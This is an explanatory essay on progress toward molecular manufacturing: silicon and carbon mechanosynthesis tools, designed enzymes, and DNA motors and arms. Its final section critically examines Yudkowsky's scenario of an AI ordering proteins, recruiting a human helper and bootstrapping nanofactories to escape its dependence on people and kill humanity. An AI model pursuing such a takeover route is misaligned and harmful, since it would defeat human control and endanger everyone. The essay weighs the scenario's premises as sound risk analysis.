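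Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair from 5.213 to 5.488 electronvolts. They also shortened the legs so the molecule had fewer ways to sit on the surface. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind.

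Given 163 successes in a row, the true failure rate is probably below 2%. The extra bond strength, about 0.28 electronvolts, is some 40 times the typical thermal energy at 77 K, so heat is unlikely to obscure the difference. Bond strengths explain why the carbon stays on the tool better than they explain why the silicon always comes out, because the carbon is now bonded more weakly to the silicon than to the cage. If the carbon-silicon bond breaks, nothing changes and the operators try again more deeply, so the count would not include that outcome. Blue and colleagues credit the improvement to the exchange of a single atom, but they changed the legs at the same time and did not report a test that separates the two changes.

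The redesign is the best evidence so far that chemists can choose what a mechanosynthetic tool does. The new working end, two carbon atoms on an all-carbon cage, is the one Freitas and Merkle had proposed for their hydrogen-removing tool. Calculation was reliable here because the change in bond strength was fairly large, but it was unreliable for predicting whether the first tool would give up its carbon, because two bonds were almost equally strong. Better calculations would help with such close cases, which are likely to be common once designers need dozens of different reactions.

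Using the new tool at 77 K, the team removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L shape into the surface. Cooling to 77 K is much cheaper than cooling to 4 K, but it is a harder test because thermal movement is more than four times as large. Nobody has reported the same reliability at room temperature, where the movement would be twice as large as at 77 K.

### How sure the identifications are

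These products can't be isolated and analysed in the usual way, so the team identifies them by comparing images with simulations. Images from scanning microscopes have misled experts before, and Alonso Perez and colleagues warn that "the most misleading images are often those that directly confirm our expectations". In 2013 a research group published images that seemed to show hydrogen bonds, the weak links between neighbouring molecules, as sharp lines. The Nottingham group had similar images. Other researchers then reproduced such lines in a model that left out those bonds and relied on the bending of a molecule at the end of the tip. A further experiment found comparable lines between atoms that had no bond.

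The evidence for the carbon pairs goes beyond a single matching image. The tool's appearance changes consistently after each kind of reaction, and the operators can check the site with several other tools. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, also used a different method. They put acetylene, which has two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and used electrons to knock the hydrogen off. This left three kinds of feature that could turn into one another but never back into acetylene. These match the features that Blue and colleagues saw after carbon donation, and one of them is the trough-spanning pair in the X.

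The four-atom chain has no such second source. Its image resembles the simulation but lacks one feature, and Cowie and colleagues attribute the absence to limited resolution. They also calculate that the chain is over 2 electronvolts more stable than the alternatives. The identification is probably right, but it depends more on theory.

MacLean and colleagues also work at CBN, so their experiment uses an independent method but does not come from an independent group. Blue and colleagues declare that the company has filed patents on the work and hopes to commercialise it, and that the underlying data are its intellectual property. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview for readers interested in cryonics, lists independent replication among the open questions. Barrera and colleagues do describe in detail how to make the probes and prepare the surfaces, so a well-equipped laboratory with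 the right molecules could attempt a replication.

### From eighteen atoms to a billion

The Nanofactory Collaboration's roadmap divided the remaining work into four problems: making mechanosynthesis work, programming it to build whole parts, running it in parallel on a massive scale, and designing the machines to be built. CBN has made progress on the first. Solving the other three depends on how far its methods can be extended.

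At 93% yield per step, ten uncorrected steps all succeed about 48% of the time, and a hundred about 0.07% of the time, so error correction is essential for anything larger than the X. Inverted-mode STM has an advantage here because it can inspect each site before the next step. Drexler suggested in 1981 that machines could check their work, but he had no instrument to do it with. Inverted-mode STM is such an instrument, at least for atoms still on the surface.

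Suppose an operator could notice every failure, undo it and try again. Allowing one retry at each step would raise the chance of completing a hundred steps from 0.07% to about 61%, and allowing two would raise it to 97%. With up to seven attempts at each step, the chance of completing even ten million steps would be about 92%. Each step would take only 1.08 attempts on average, so the retries themselves would add little time.

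Some failures may be impossible to undo. In one case, Blue and colleagues made a simple correction by removing a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind. MacLean and colleagues suggest that electron pulses might move misplaced carbon pairs into the right position. They saw nine such switches, all on bare silicon, and pulses of that strength might also knock hydrogen off a covered surface. The more worrying cases are the 11 outcomes out of 351 that Cowie and colleagues saw only once each and could not explain. If nobody can repair those, a hundred-step sequence will succeed only about 4% of the time, even if the operators correct every other error.

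The method is also slow. Cowie and colleagues do not say how long a transfer takes, but each one involves several images and approaches, so ten minutes is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one instrument would take about 9,500 years to place a billion atoms in pairs. Those atoms would make a diamond cube about 180 nanometres wide, roughly the size of the fabricator that Phoenix assumed as his starting point.

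Automation would help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that already manipulates single molecules. At one second per transfer, a billion atoms would still take 16 years, but a route that relies on machines copying themselves needs to build only the first machine this way. Drexler's minimal diamondoid machine has 20 million atoms, which would take one instrument 190 years at ten minutes per transfer but less than four months at one second. Speed alone doesn't rule out building a first machine with a microscope. It looks harder to place all 20 million atoms correctly, using many more kinds of reaction than anyone has demonstrated.

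Each tool also works only once. After transferring its carbon, it ends in a bare germanium atom, and the operators move on to a fresh molecule. The tools in Freitas and Merkle's scheme would recharge, but this has been shown only in calculations so far. Fresh tools may be enough for quite a while. With one usable tool in every 50-nanometre square, the half a billion needed to place a billion atoms would fit on little more than a square millimetre, but the microscope can't scan that much area at once. Barrera and colleagues report a scanning area of 10 by 7 micrometres for one of their instruments. At the same spacing, that area would hold about 28,000 tools, enough to place 56,000 atoms. The operators would then have to move the probe to a new area with the unfinished product still attached.

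Making many copies of the probe is fairly easy, since the etching process can produce them in arrays. For one of their tests, Barrera and colleagues made small silicon peaks about 4 micrometres apart, or 62,500 per square millimetre. If every peak could place a carbon pair every ten minutes, the array would place a billion atoms in about eight weeks. However, these would form 62,500 separate objects of 16,000 atoms each, rather than one object of a billion. A rigid array also couldn't work with the present tools, because they land in random places, and when one peak was exactly over a tool, most of the others would not be. Either the tools would have to sit in a regular grid, or each peak would need its own motor, accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre.

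Current methods also restrict the shape of the product. Every transfer so far has used a straight approach along one axis, with a tool that stands only about half a nanometre above a flat surface. If the product had a deep hollow, its rim would hit that surface before the tool could reach the bottom. In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Durand lists the approach path, the tool and the build site among the things operators can adjust. More complicated paths might make more reactions possible, but they wouldn't let a short tool into a deep hole, so designs prepared in advance would have to account for this limit.

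The list of materials is growing slowly. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an earlier CBN molecule that presents a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest useful piece for building with carbon. Rohe's *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a talk on the programme of a Canadian physics conference in June 2026, is about placing carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. Such pieces matter because a diamondoid part needs hydrogen on its outside, and because a pair with one hydrogen has two different ends, so a builder has to control its orientation. Ordinary chemical analysis can't identify these products either, so Rohe's team identified them by converting them into one another with further mechanical reactions.

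None of the structures built so far is a tool. The 18-atom X can't place an atom, and chemists still make every tool molecule in a flask. CBN has a good first tool for bootstrapping along the hard pathway, but has not yet used it to make a better one.

In gene-h's *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026), a Hacker News thread about the carbon experiments, a user whose name, jeremybarton, matches that of a co-author wrote that scaling up would take "LOTS of manipulators". He suggested either using the new method to build manipulators that copy themselves, or using proteins, folded DNA and nanoelectronics to make "less effective manipulators that we could build today". Another user thought that billions of building processes would have to run at once and that any practical application was more than a decade away.

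## Designed proteins and DNA machines as the first generation of tools

The soft pathway has attracted far more work than the hard one, because designed proteins and folded DNA are useful in medicine whether or not they lead to a nanofactory. In his March 2024 essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler wrote that deep learning had removed protein design as an obstacle "after 40 years of disappointing progress". He also warned that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. He thought the prospect "less important than [it] might seem", since ordinary advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

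### Predicting a fold and generating one

AlphaFold 2 learned from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out by 2020. Given a new amino acid sequence, it first collects related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a bulkier amino acid on one side of a contact usually needs a smaller one on the other side to fit. The network uses these clues to estimate how far apart the amino acids are, adjusts the estimates until they fit together in three dimensions, and outputs a position for every atom and a confidence score for each part of the chain.

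RFdiffusion, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, does the reverse and starts without a sequence. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, describes it as a process of removing noise. Programmers scramble the parts of real proteins and train the network to restore them. To design a new protein, the network starts from a random cloud of amino acids and removes the noise step by step. There is no real protein under this noise, so the network produces a new, realistic shape. A designer can fix certain atoms, such as the few that will carry out a reaction, and the network builds the rest of the protein around them.

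The original RFdiffusion produces only the path of the protein chain. A second network, ProteinMPNN, then chooses amino acids that should fold along that path, and AlphaFold predicts a shape from the chosen sequence. Designers throw out any design whose predicted shape differs from the plan. This check is useful but not independent, since all three networks were trained on largely the same structures.

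*De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of RFdiffusion that generates every atom, including the side chains that carry out most of a protein's chemistry. A designer can specify which atoms should form hydrogen bonds or how deeply a molecule should sit in the protein's pocket. RFdiffusion3 runs about ten times as fast as RFdiffusion2. When the team generated proteins without specifying a function, AlphaFold 3 predicted that 98% of the designs could fold to within 0.15 nanometres of the intended structure.

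### How often designs work in the laboratory

The easiest job for a designed protein is to bind to a chosen target, which is also how self-assembling parts recognise each other. Before these networks, Baker's group tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% of them bound. RFdiffusion raised the share to about 19% across five targets in 2023, and BindCraft, a program published in 2025, averaged about 46%. These figures depend on which targets the designers chose and how weak a bond they counted as a success. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports some very strong binders with picomolar affinity, which means that they stay bound to their targets even at concentrations of around a trillionth of a mole per litre.

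Binding to DNA is harder, and Drexler's revised plan of 2006 requires it because the plan uses proteins attached at chosen points on a DNA framework. Butcher and colleagues tested five designs for DNA binding, and one bound, about a million times more weakly than a picomolar binder.

Enzymes are even harder to design, because an enzyme has to hold several groups of atoms in place to within a fraction of a bond length while the molecule it is working on changes shape. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, Lauko, Pellock and colleagues (2025) took on a reaction that had defeated earlier designers. A serine hydrolase cuts an ester, a molecule whose two halves are joined through an oxygen atom. The amino acid serine attacks the ester and stays bonded to one half while the other drifts away. A water molecule then has to free the bonded half before the enzyme can start again.

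In the first two rounds, the active designs stopped after about one reaction each, with half an ester stuck to the serine. This is a chemical version of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, since the tool couldn't release what it had bound. For the third round, the team added the groups that natural enzymes use to release the second half, and two of the 132 designs kept working.

The team also had a new way to choose designs, using another neural network called PLACER. For each step of the reaction, PLACER predicts many possible arrangements of the atoms around the active site. If the important groups are often out of position, the design is probably bad. The number of designs that reacted with an ester rose from 2 of 129 in the first round, which didn't use PLACER, to 10 of 192 in the second, which did. That difference could be due to chance, but the share with a reactive serine rose from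 3% to 17%, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

Other campaigns have done better since. The designs in *Computational design of metallohydrolases* (2026) cut esters using a zinc ion, and those in *Computational design of metalloproteases* (2025) cut the much tougher bonds that link amino acids in a protein. Butcher and colleagues used cysteine, a more reactive relative of serine. In *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?*, Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026) counted the successes among the zinc enzymes.

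| Designed enzymes | Tested | Worked | What counted as working | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serine hydrolases, round 1 | 129 | 2 (1.6%) | Reacted with an ester at least once | Lauko and colleagues |
| Serine hydrolases, round 2 | 192 | 10 (5.2%) | Reacted with an ester at least once | Lauko and colleagues |
| Serine hydrolases, round 3 | 132 | 20 (15%) | Reacted with an ester at least once; two did so repeatedly | Lauko and colleagues |
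| Zinc metallohydrolases | 192 | 16 (8%) | Had a measured efficiency | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cysteine hydrolases | 190 | 35 (18%) | Cut esters repeatedly | Butcher and colleagues |
| Zinc metalloproteases | 135 | About 49 (36%) | Cut a protein chain at the intended site | *Computational design of metalloproteases* |

The reactions in the table differ, and so do the tests, so it doesn't show a clean trend. But a designer in 2025 could expect one or two hundred attempts to yield at least one working enzyme, and often several.

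El Nesr, Dürr and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot design of a de novo metalloenzyme*, needed even fewer designs. Their program evolves designs over many generations, scoring each on several criteria, such as how well it would hold two zinc ions. According to Rosetta Commons' *A Zero-Shot Approach to de novo Metalloenzyme Design* (2026), the team tested only three designs in the laboratory and found one that removes phosphate groups about as well as natural enzymes do. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

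### How fast the enzymes are

Two numbers describe an enzyme's speed. The turnover rate is how many molecules it converts per second when it always has another molecule available. Catalytic efficiency, measured in M⁻¹ s⁻¹, also accounts for how well the enzyme catches molecules when they are scarce. Arren Bar-Even and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute surveyed thousands of natural enzymes in 2011 and found that a typical one converts about ten molecules per second, with an efficiency of about 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹.

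The most efficient serine hydrolase that Lauko and colleagues designed has a catalytic efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹, twice the median for natural enzymes. This is because it binds the ester very tightly. It converts only one molecule every 18 seconds, nearly 200 times slower than a typical enzyme. Tight binding would help an enzyme floating in a cell, but it would be of little use in a molecular factory, where a conveyor brings each molecule to the tool and the turnover rate determines how fast the tool works.

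*Long-Range Electrostatics in Serine Proteases*, an independent paper published in February 2025, argued that the designed hydrolases' turnover rate was still orders of magnitude too low to be practically useful. It was criticizing the 2024 preprint, in which Lauko and colleagues reported a best efficiency of 3,800. The final paper raised that 58-fold, but the fastest turnover it describes is only about 0.2 molecules per second, twice the preprint's best, so the criticism still holds for these enzymes.

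*Complete computational design of high efficiency Kemp elimination* (2025) reports a designed enzyme that converts 30 molecules per second, with a catalytic efficiency above 10⁵ M⁻¹s⁻¹. It also reports a related design that survives temperatures over 85 °C. Chemists like Kemp elimination as a test reaction because it is fairly easy to speed up. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, maintains that even computer-improved enzymes for this reaction generally fall short of natural ones. The two accounts differ partly because they use different comparisons. Thirty molecules per second compares well with the median enzyme but is slow next to triose phosphate isomerase, Whitesides's "perfect" enzyme, which converts thousands per second.

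Harder reactions are slower in absolute terms. The best designed metalloprotease speeds up the cutting of a protein chain more than 10⁸-fold. Without a catalyst, a peptide bond in water has a half-life of roughly 400 years. A 10⁸-fold speed-up shortens this to about two minutes, whereas a fast natural protease needs milliseconds.

Suppose a builder needed one enzyme-like reaction for each of the 20 million atoms in Drexler's minimal diamondoid machine. The job would take three years at 0.2 reactions per second, or eight days at 30 per second. Trillions of enzymes can work in parallel in one test tube, so total output could still be high at low speeds, but each object would take a long time to finish, and one wrong reaction along the way could ruin it. One of the designed serine hydrolases stopped working after about ten reactions.

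### Knowing which designs will work

The cysteine hydrolase campaign began with 130,000 protein shapes, but laboratories can typically test only one or two hundred designs. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined 33 scores that designers use, or could use, to choose among candidates.

One of their tests used digestive enzymes that cells first make in an inactive form. The groups that do the chemistry sit in almost the same places before and after activation, typically within about 0.02 nanometres, but only the activated form works. A score that responded to catalysis would therefore differ between the two forms. When given one active and one inactive protein, the best score ranked the active one higher 61% of the time, while the best of 39 meaningless scores would typically reach 63% by chance.

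The same score did better on the 192 zinc enzymes, with 80%. But the 16 that worked came from only eight families of similar shapes, and five successes within one family shouldn't be counted as five independent ones. The designers had also filtered the zinc designs beforehand, so the test measures only how well a score picks out the good ones from designs that all looked promising.

Other groups have found similar results. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* describes successful enzymes found by screening as few as 35 sequences, but a "negligible correlation" between predicted rank and actual activity. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 tested binder designs in which the prediction networks' confidence predicted success poorly and a physics-based score improved selection.

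Some of the errors come from the training data. Rosetta Commons reports that AlphaFold 3 and similar models could assign high confidence to zinc sites that make no biological sense. Experimenters often add zinc to help proteins crystallise, and the stray ions end up in the published structures. El Nesr and colleagues retrained their own model on a cleaned dataset, which helped. An AI designer with better judgement might catch more such problems, but it would need experiments to discover some of them.

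### Designed parts that move

A machine also needs parts that move in a controlled way. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Courbet, Hansen and colleagues designed protein rings and axles to fit through them, like the parts of rotary motors in cells. Six of 26 rings and 24 of 60 axles came out at the expected size. The hard part was fitting them together, because the ring and axle fall apart if they attract each other too weakly, and the ring locks if the attraction is too strong in one position.

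In one design, the calculated energy has eight dips around the axle, 45 degrees apart. Electron microscope images showed the rings in two arrangements that differed by 45 degrees and were about equally common, as the calculation predicted. Because the molecules were frozen, the images can't show whether a ring turned or assembled at that angle. Nothing drives the rings, so any turning would be random motion back and forth.

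In 2023 Baker's group designed hinge proteins, which switch between two definite shapes when a chosen molecule binds to them. In spring 2026 protein designers were still working toward a protein that uses chemical fuel to move through a whole cycle of shapes, as natural motor proteins do.

Researchers who build with DNA are further ahead with motors. In DNA origami, a couple of hundred short strands pin one long strand into a planned shape. DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair by simple rules. *Nanoscale rotary apparatus formed from tight-fitting 3D DNA components* describes a 32-nanometre rotor, built in 2016, that could turn freely in a bearing made of two clamps but had no drive. In 2022, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built a DNA motor that an alternating electric field turns steadily in one direction, at up to about 250 revolutions per minute. The field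 pushes equally both ways, but small obstacles around the base act as a ratchet and keep the rotation in one direction.

### DNA machines that position and copy

In 2018 Enzo Kopperger, Friedrich Simmel and colleagues in Munich reported a DNA robotic arm 25 nanometres long that pivots on a square plate 55 nanometres wide. DNA carries a negative charge, so an electric field can swing the arm to any angle within milliseconds. That is about 100,000 times as fast as earlier DNA devices, which moved only when somebody added new strands to the liquid. The arm carried molecules and gold particles over tens of nanometres.

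On its own, such an arm is too floppy for chemistry. If it is as stiff as a typical bundle of six DNA double helices, its tip should stray by about 1.7 nanometres at room temperature, seven times the distance between neighbouring sites on diamond. The Munich group got around this by placing short strands on the plate, which catch the arm when it comes near and hold it at a definite spot. Drexler's idea for a first printer uses the same trick, with the fit of the block correcting for a badly aimed head. One field moves every arm in the liquid at once, so the arms can all make the same thing but can't be controlled separately.

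DNA structures can also multiply, in a limited sense. At New York University, Xiaojin He, Nadrian Seeman, Paul Chaikin and colleagues (2017) made small DNA rafts that copy a pattern. Loose rafts in the liquid stick to matching places on a pair that is already joined. Ultraviolet light bonds the new rafts to each other, and heat then separates the new pair from the old one. After 24 cycles, the group had more than seven million copies, which is growth of about 1.93-fold per cycle. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million.

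That is almost 23 doublings, more than a third of the sixty that would take Drexler's smallest machine to a kilogram. But the process copied only the arrangement of the rafts. The experimenters had to fold and supply every raft beforehand, so making a thousand times as many copies would have required them to supply a thousand times as many rafts.

In 2023 the same laboratory went further with a DNA machine about 100 nanometres across, which Feng Zhou and colleagues called an industrial nanorobot. It grabs separate DNA parts, folds to bring them together at the right angle, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them, releases the product and returns to its starting shape. Operators control each stage with temperature and light. The robot can also make copies of itself from supplied parts. It comes closer than any other machine on the soft pathway to a builder that reproduces, and it positions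 its workpieces. But its products are also made of DNA and are no stiffer than the robot itself.

### A molecule that directs synthesis

David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester builds much smaller machines by chemical synthesis. In 2013 the group threaded a ring onto a molecular track carrying three amino acids. As the ring moved along the track, it detached each amino acid in turn and added it to a short chain attached to the ring. The order on the track therefore determined the order in the product, somewhat as in a ribosome. Each addition took about 12 hours, compared with tens of milliseconds in a bacterium.

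The track fixed that machine's program. In 2017 Salma Kassem, Leigh and colleagues built a programmable one. Its arm holds a molecule beside one of two active sites, and changing the acidity of the liquid swings the arm to the other. The two sites steer the same reaction towards mirror-image results. The chemists ran two reactions in sequence and chose a site for each, which gave four possible programs. The four products had the same atoms and bonds but different three-dimensional shapes. Each program produced an excess of the intended shape, though not a pure sample.

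This is positional control over a chemical reaction in a liquid at ordinary temperatures, which Smalley had doubted was possible without something like an enzyme. The machine is far from a general builder, since it has two sites and performs two steps, and a person has to add the next ingredient.

### The missing second generation

Mindplex's *Launching MSEP*, an account of a new software platform for exploring molecular machines, describes Drexler's idea that engineers would next move from today's proteins to self-assembled molecular 3D printers with frameworks, moving parts and motors. Most of these components now exist separately. Designers have made protein cages up to 100 nanometres across, and DNA frames, hinges and field-driven motors. But in the 1981 argument, the first machines must also build successors from something tougher, and none of the machines described here has used positional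 assembly to build a material stiffer than the one it is made of.

The nearest attempts each achieve part of it. In 2023 Fatima Davila-Hernandez and colleagues, working with Baker, designed proteins with a flat face whose charged groups match the spacing of atoms in calcite, the mineral in many seashells. Calcite crystals, which are about 35 times as stiff as protein, formed on them in water. However, the protein only influenced how the crystal started and which form it took. After that, ions arrived at random and settled wherever the crystal had room for them, so nobody could have used this protein to leave a hole in the crystal or put a shaft through it. Chemists have also coated DNA origami with silica, which keeps the planned shape and stiffens it, but this silica is a glass, with its atoms in no planned order.

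Another approach starts with enzymes that join atoms. Most enzymes designed so far use water to cut molecules apart, but a few now build them. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* includes enzymes that link two molecules through a new carbon-carbon bond. In *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined computer design with rounds of mutation and selection to make enzymes that attach nitrogen at a chosen carbon-hydrogen bond, a reaction with a high energy barrier and no natural counterpart. The product is a small ring used in many drugs.

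A builder of diamondoid would also have to choose one carbon-hydrogen bond among many. Some natural enzymes can already add oxygen at one particular kind of corner on adamantane, the smallest diamond-like cage, so proteins can do selective chemistry on stiff carbon structures. But each of these enzymes releases its product, a molecule of a few dozen atoms, instead of holding it, shifting it by one site and adding the next atom. A ribosome does hold its product while building it, but that product is a flexible chain that can leave through a tunnel, whereas a tool building a solid would need to reach all around it.

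Soft machines could also skip the chemistry by picking up stiff parts that already exist. In 2010, researchers used DNA origami to hold carbon nanotubes in a planned cross. A machine built this way would have stiff pieces with soft joints, and the joints would determine how far it wobbles. It might place large blocks accurately enough, but not single atoms.

Drexler's word "unblocked" therefore fits protein folds and binders, and increasingly enzymes. But this progress doesn't show much about the move to stiffer materials, where Richard Jones expected the route to fail. The lack of results there is only weak evidence that he was right, because few groups seem to have tried. Drexler had expected every step to pay for itself, but so far the buyers have been drug and vaccine makers, who want proteins that work in water and don't need machines that work outside it.

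## The scenario in which an AI orders proteins and builds upward

The scenario that made nanotechnology part of the debate about AI risk can start with proteins that work only in water. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how an AI with little more than an internet connection might take the soft pathway far faster than any human laboratory.

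In this account, the AI learns to design proteins that fold and do particular chemical jobs. It orders them from commercial laboratories and gets somebody to combine them. The proteins form a primitive machine that follows instructions from outside, somewhat as a ribosome follows a gene. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it reaches molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI could solve protein folding.

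He didn't expect an AI to follow these exact steps. If one step failed, it would look for another, much as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. The AI's goal would be to get fast infrastructure of its own, because people make its chips and supply its electricity, and it can't do without them until it has something to replace them.

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, tells the story in one paragraph. In this version, the proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory", which leads to "diamondoid bacteria". These microscopic machines would copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, and could wipe out humanity without warning. Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful AI could do, and much of the later debate has been about that label.

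In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They deliberately left molecular manufacturing out of the book's takeover story and discuss it in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could develop the technology, because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and the testing wouldn't have to take long. They say nothing critical in the book depends on this guess, since they expect humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway, though they still think it would probably find some technology at least as powerful.

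### Five premises

The scenario works only if five things are true, and by late 2026 only one of them clearly is.

| Premise | Late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can design proteins that fold and function as planned | Partly met | AI predicts most folds well, but most designed enzymes still fail |
| Somebody will make the proteins to order | Met | Companies already sold this service in 2008 |
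| The proteins form a machine that takes instructions | Partly met | DNA machines obey outside signals but can do very few things |
| Each machine builds a better one | Unmet | No soft machine has used positional assembly to build anything stiffer than itself |
| Few attempts fail | Unmet | Designers usually test dozens of enzymes or more to find one that works |

Yudkowsky's predictions have held up best on protein folding. He recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how anyone knew that even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers, and that they asked less often after AlphaFold 2. An exact simulation of folding would have taken a great deal of computation, but AlphaFold avoided the need for one by learning from known structures, and an AI might find similar shortcuts elsewhere. However, AlphaFold was trained on the results of decades of experiments, whereas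 researchers have published only hundreds of trials of tools that place atoms on a solid surface.

Yudkowsky's 2008 version also requires more than folding. Its proteins must "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction", which is closer to designing a set of enzymes that work together. Designers can now make single enzymes, though most are slow, and nobody has designed a set that can act as a builder.

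He suggested that the first machine might take its instructions from patterns of sound. Some readers objected that sound is far too coarse to aim at one machine among many, since even the highest note a person can hear has a wavelength of about 7.5 centimetres in water, nearly a million times the width of a 100-nanometre machine. But the AI wouldn't need to aim the sound, because it could send every machine the same instructions. Merkle designed his assembler to take instructions from pressure pulses in a liquid, which can reach every copy at once, and the Munich DNA arms all respond to the same electric field.

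*one does not simply replace the humans*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, raises a more serious problem. A microscopic machine has too little computing power to run a clever AI, so something outside must direct it, and the person with the beaker would have to connect that equipment to the internet. The AI would also need to see the results of its instructions. Operators at CBN, the Ottawa company, look at the site after placing a pair of carbon atoms and before going on. Without such checks, an AI wouldn't know that a step had failed until everything after it went wrong. Its helper would therefore have to supply measuring instruments and run a small laboratory.

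Everything after the first machine depends on soft machines building stiffer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this already happens in living things, where ribosomes make only proteins, but some of those proteins go on to make bone and wood. They infer in the book's supplement that a genome could "almost certainly" specify tiny devices that handle single atoms. Evolution would be unlikely to find such a device even if it were fairly simple, because half of one would be of no use to an organism.

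Bone shows that soft machinery can make something stiffer than itself, but it isn't an example of positional assembly. Cells control roughly where the minerals gather, and the ions then settle into the crystal by themselves. The same is true of the designed proteins that started calcite crystals in 2023. In his 2023 criticism of the scenario, the physicist who writes as titotal also asked why a wobbly biological device would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope. The biological device wouldn't hold the tool better, but a test tube can hold trillions of such devices, far more than the number of microscopes available.

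The supplement also mentions a later design for a molecular arm with only 2,596 atoms, compared with millions for the arm in *Nanosystems*. At a yield of 99.9% per atom and without repairs, about one attempt in 13 would produce the smaller arm without a flaw, while an arm of four million atoms would never come out right. Better design can therefore make the first hard machine much easier to build. But a complete builder needs more than an arm. It also needs a drive, a supply of reactive molecules and a control system.

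Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could not practically learn nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so it would have to apply abilities it had learned elsewhere. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* answers that engineers still model many complex physical systems by fitting equations to experiments. Physicists sometimes claim to derive a result from basic laws, but they often leave out details that only experiments can justify omitting. The essay grants that living cells would give an AI self-copying machines from the start, but argues that using them effectively would still be hard.

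Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that thinking can often replace testing. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would give it nearly two centuries of thought during a one-week wait. It could get more out of old data, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They concede that some waiting would remain. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. That saving is small, but their argument gets better support from the fact that most of the mapping happened in the project's last two years, after methods had improved.

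Testing many designs in parallel would help most when individual parts fail. Suppose the first machine needs 100 different proteins and each design has a 15% chance of working, roughly the rate in some recent enzyme campaigns. With 57 candidates for each part, there is a 99% chance that every part has at least one that works. That means testing 5,700 proteins, fewer than Baker's group once tested for a single binding target, although enzymes are harder to test. Someone would still have to find out which candidates work, and spare candidates don't help if all 100 parts work separately but fail when combined.

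### What a lower bound protects and what it leaves open

Yudkowsky uses "lower bound" in two senses. In physics, he claims that the best possible molecular machines are at least as good as those in *Nanosystems*, because Drexler kept to devices he could analyse. In strategy, he claims that a superintelligence's real plan would be at least as good as any plan Yudkowsky can think of.

The supplement argues for the physical claim mainly from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide, and many kinds double in 10 to 20 hours, so machines of this sort can exist. The authors think engineers could do much better, because evolution needs each small change to be useful by itself. If an improvement requires five genes at once, and a tenth of the population carries each of them, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, but an engineer can put them all in together. They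 also argue that evolution favoured materials held together weakly, such as protein, because a random change to a loosely folded chain often leaves something that still works, while a change to a tightly bonded solid rarely does.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to illustrate how far technology could surpass biology. The cell would be a pressure vessel one micrometre wide, delivering 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that the exact design may not work, and that describing a flawless diamond object is much easier than making one.

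The strategic claim doesn't depend on any one design, so finding a fault in one doesn't refute it. If a diamond gear jams, the AI can try another material, and if proteins don't work, it can start from something else. This is reasonable up to a point, since a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But the player's confidence rests on the grandmaster's past wins, and nobody has yet seen an AI, or anyone else, build a nanofactory.

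A plan sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if the plan would work. If no AI could get from proteins to diamondoid machines in a reasonable time, the claim that some other plan would succeed needs its own evidence. The physical claim doesn't provide that evidence, because it concerns what the machines could do once built, not how long building them would take. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to reach the physical limits.

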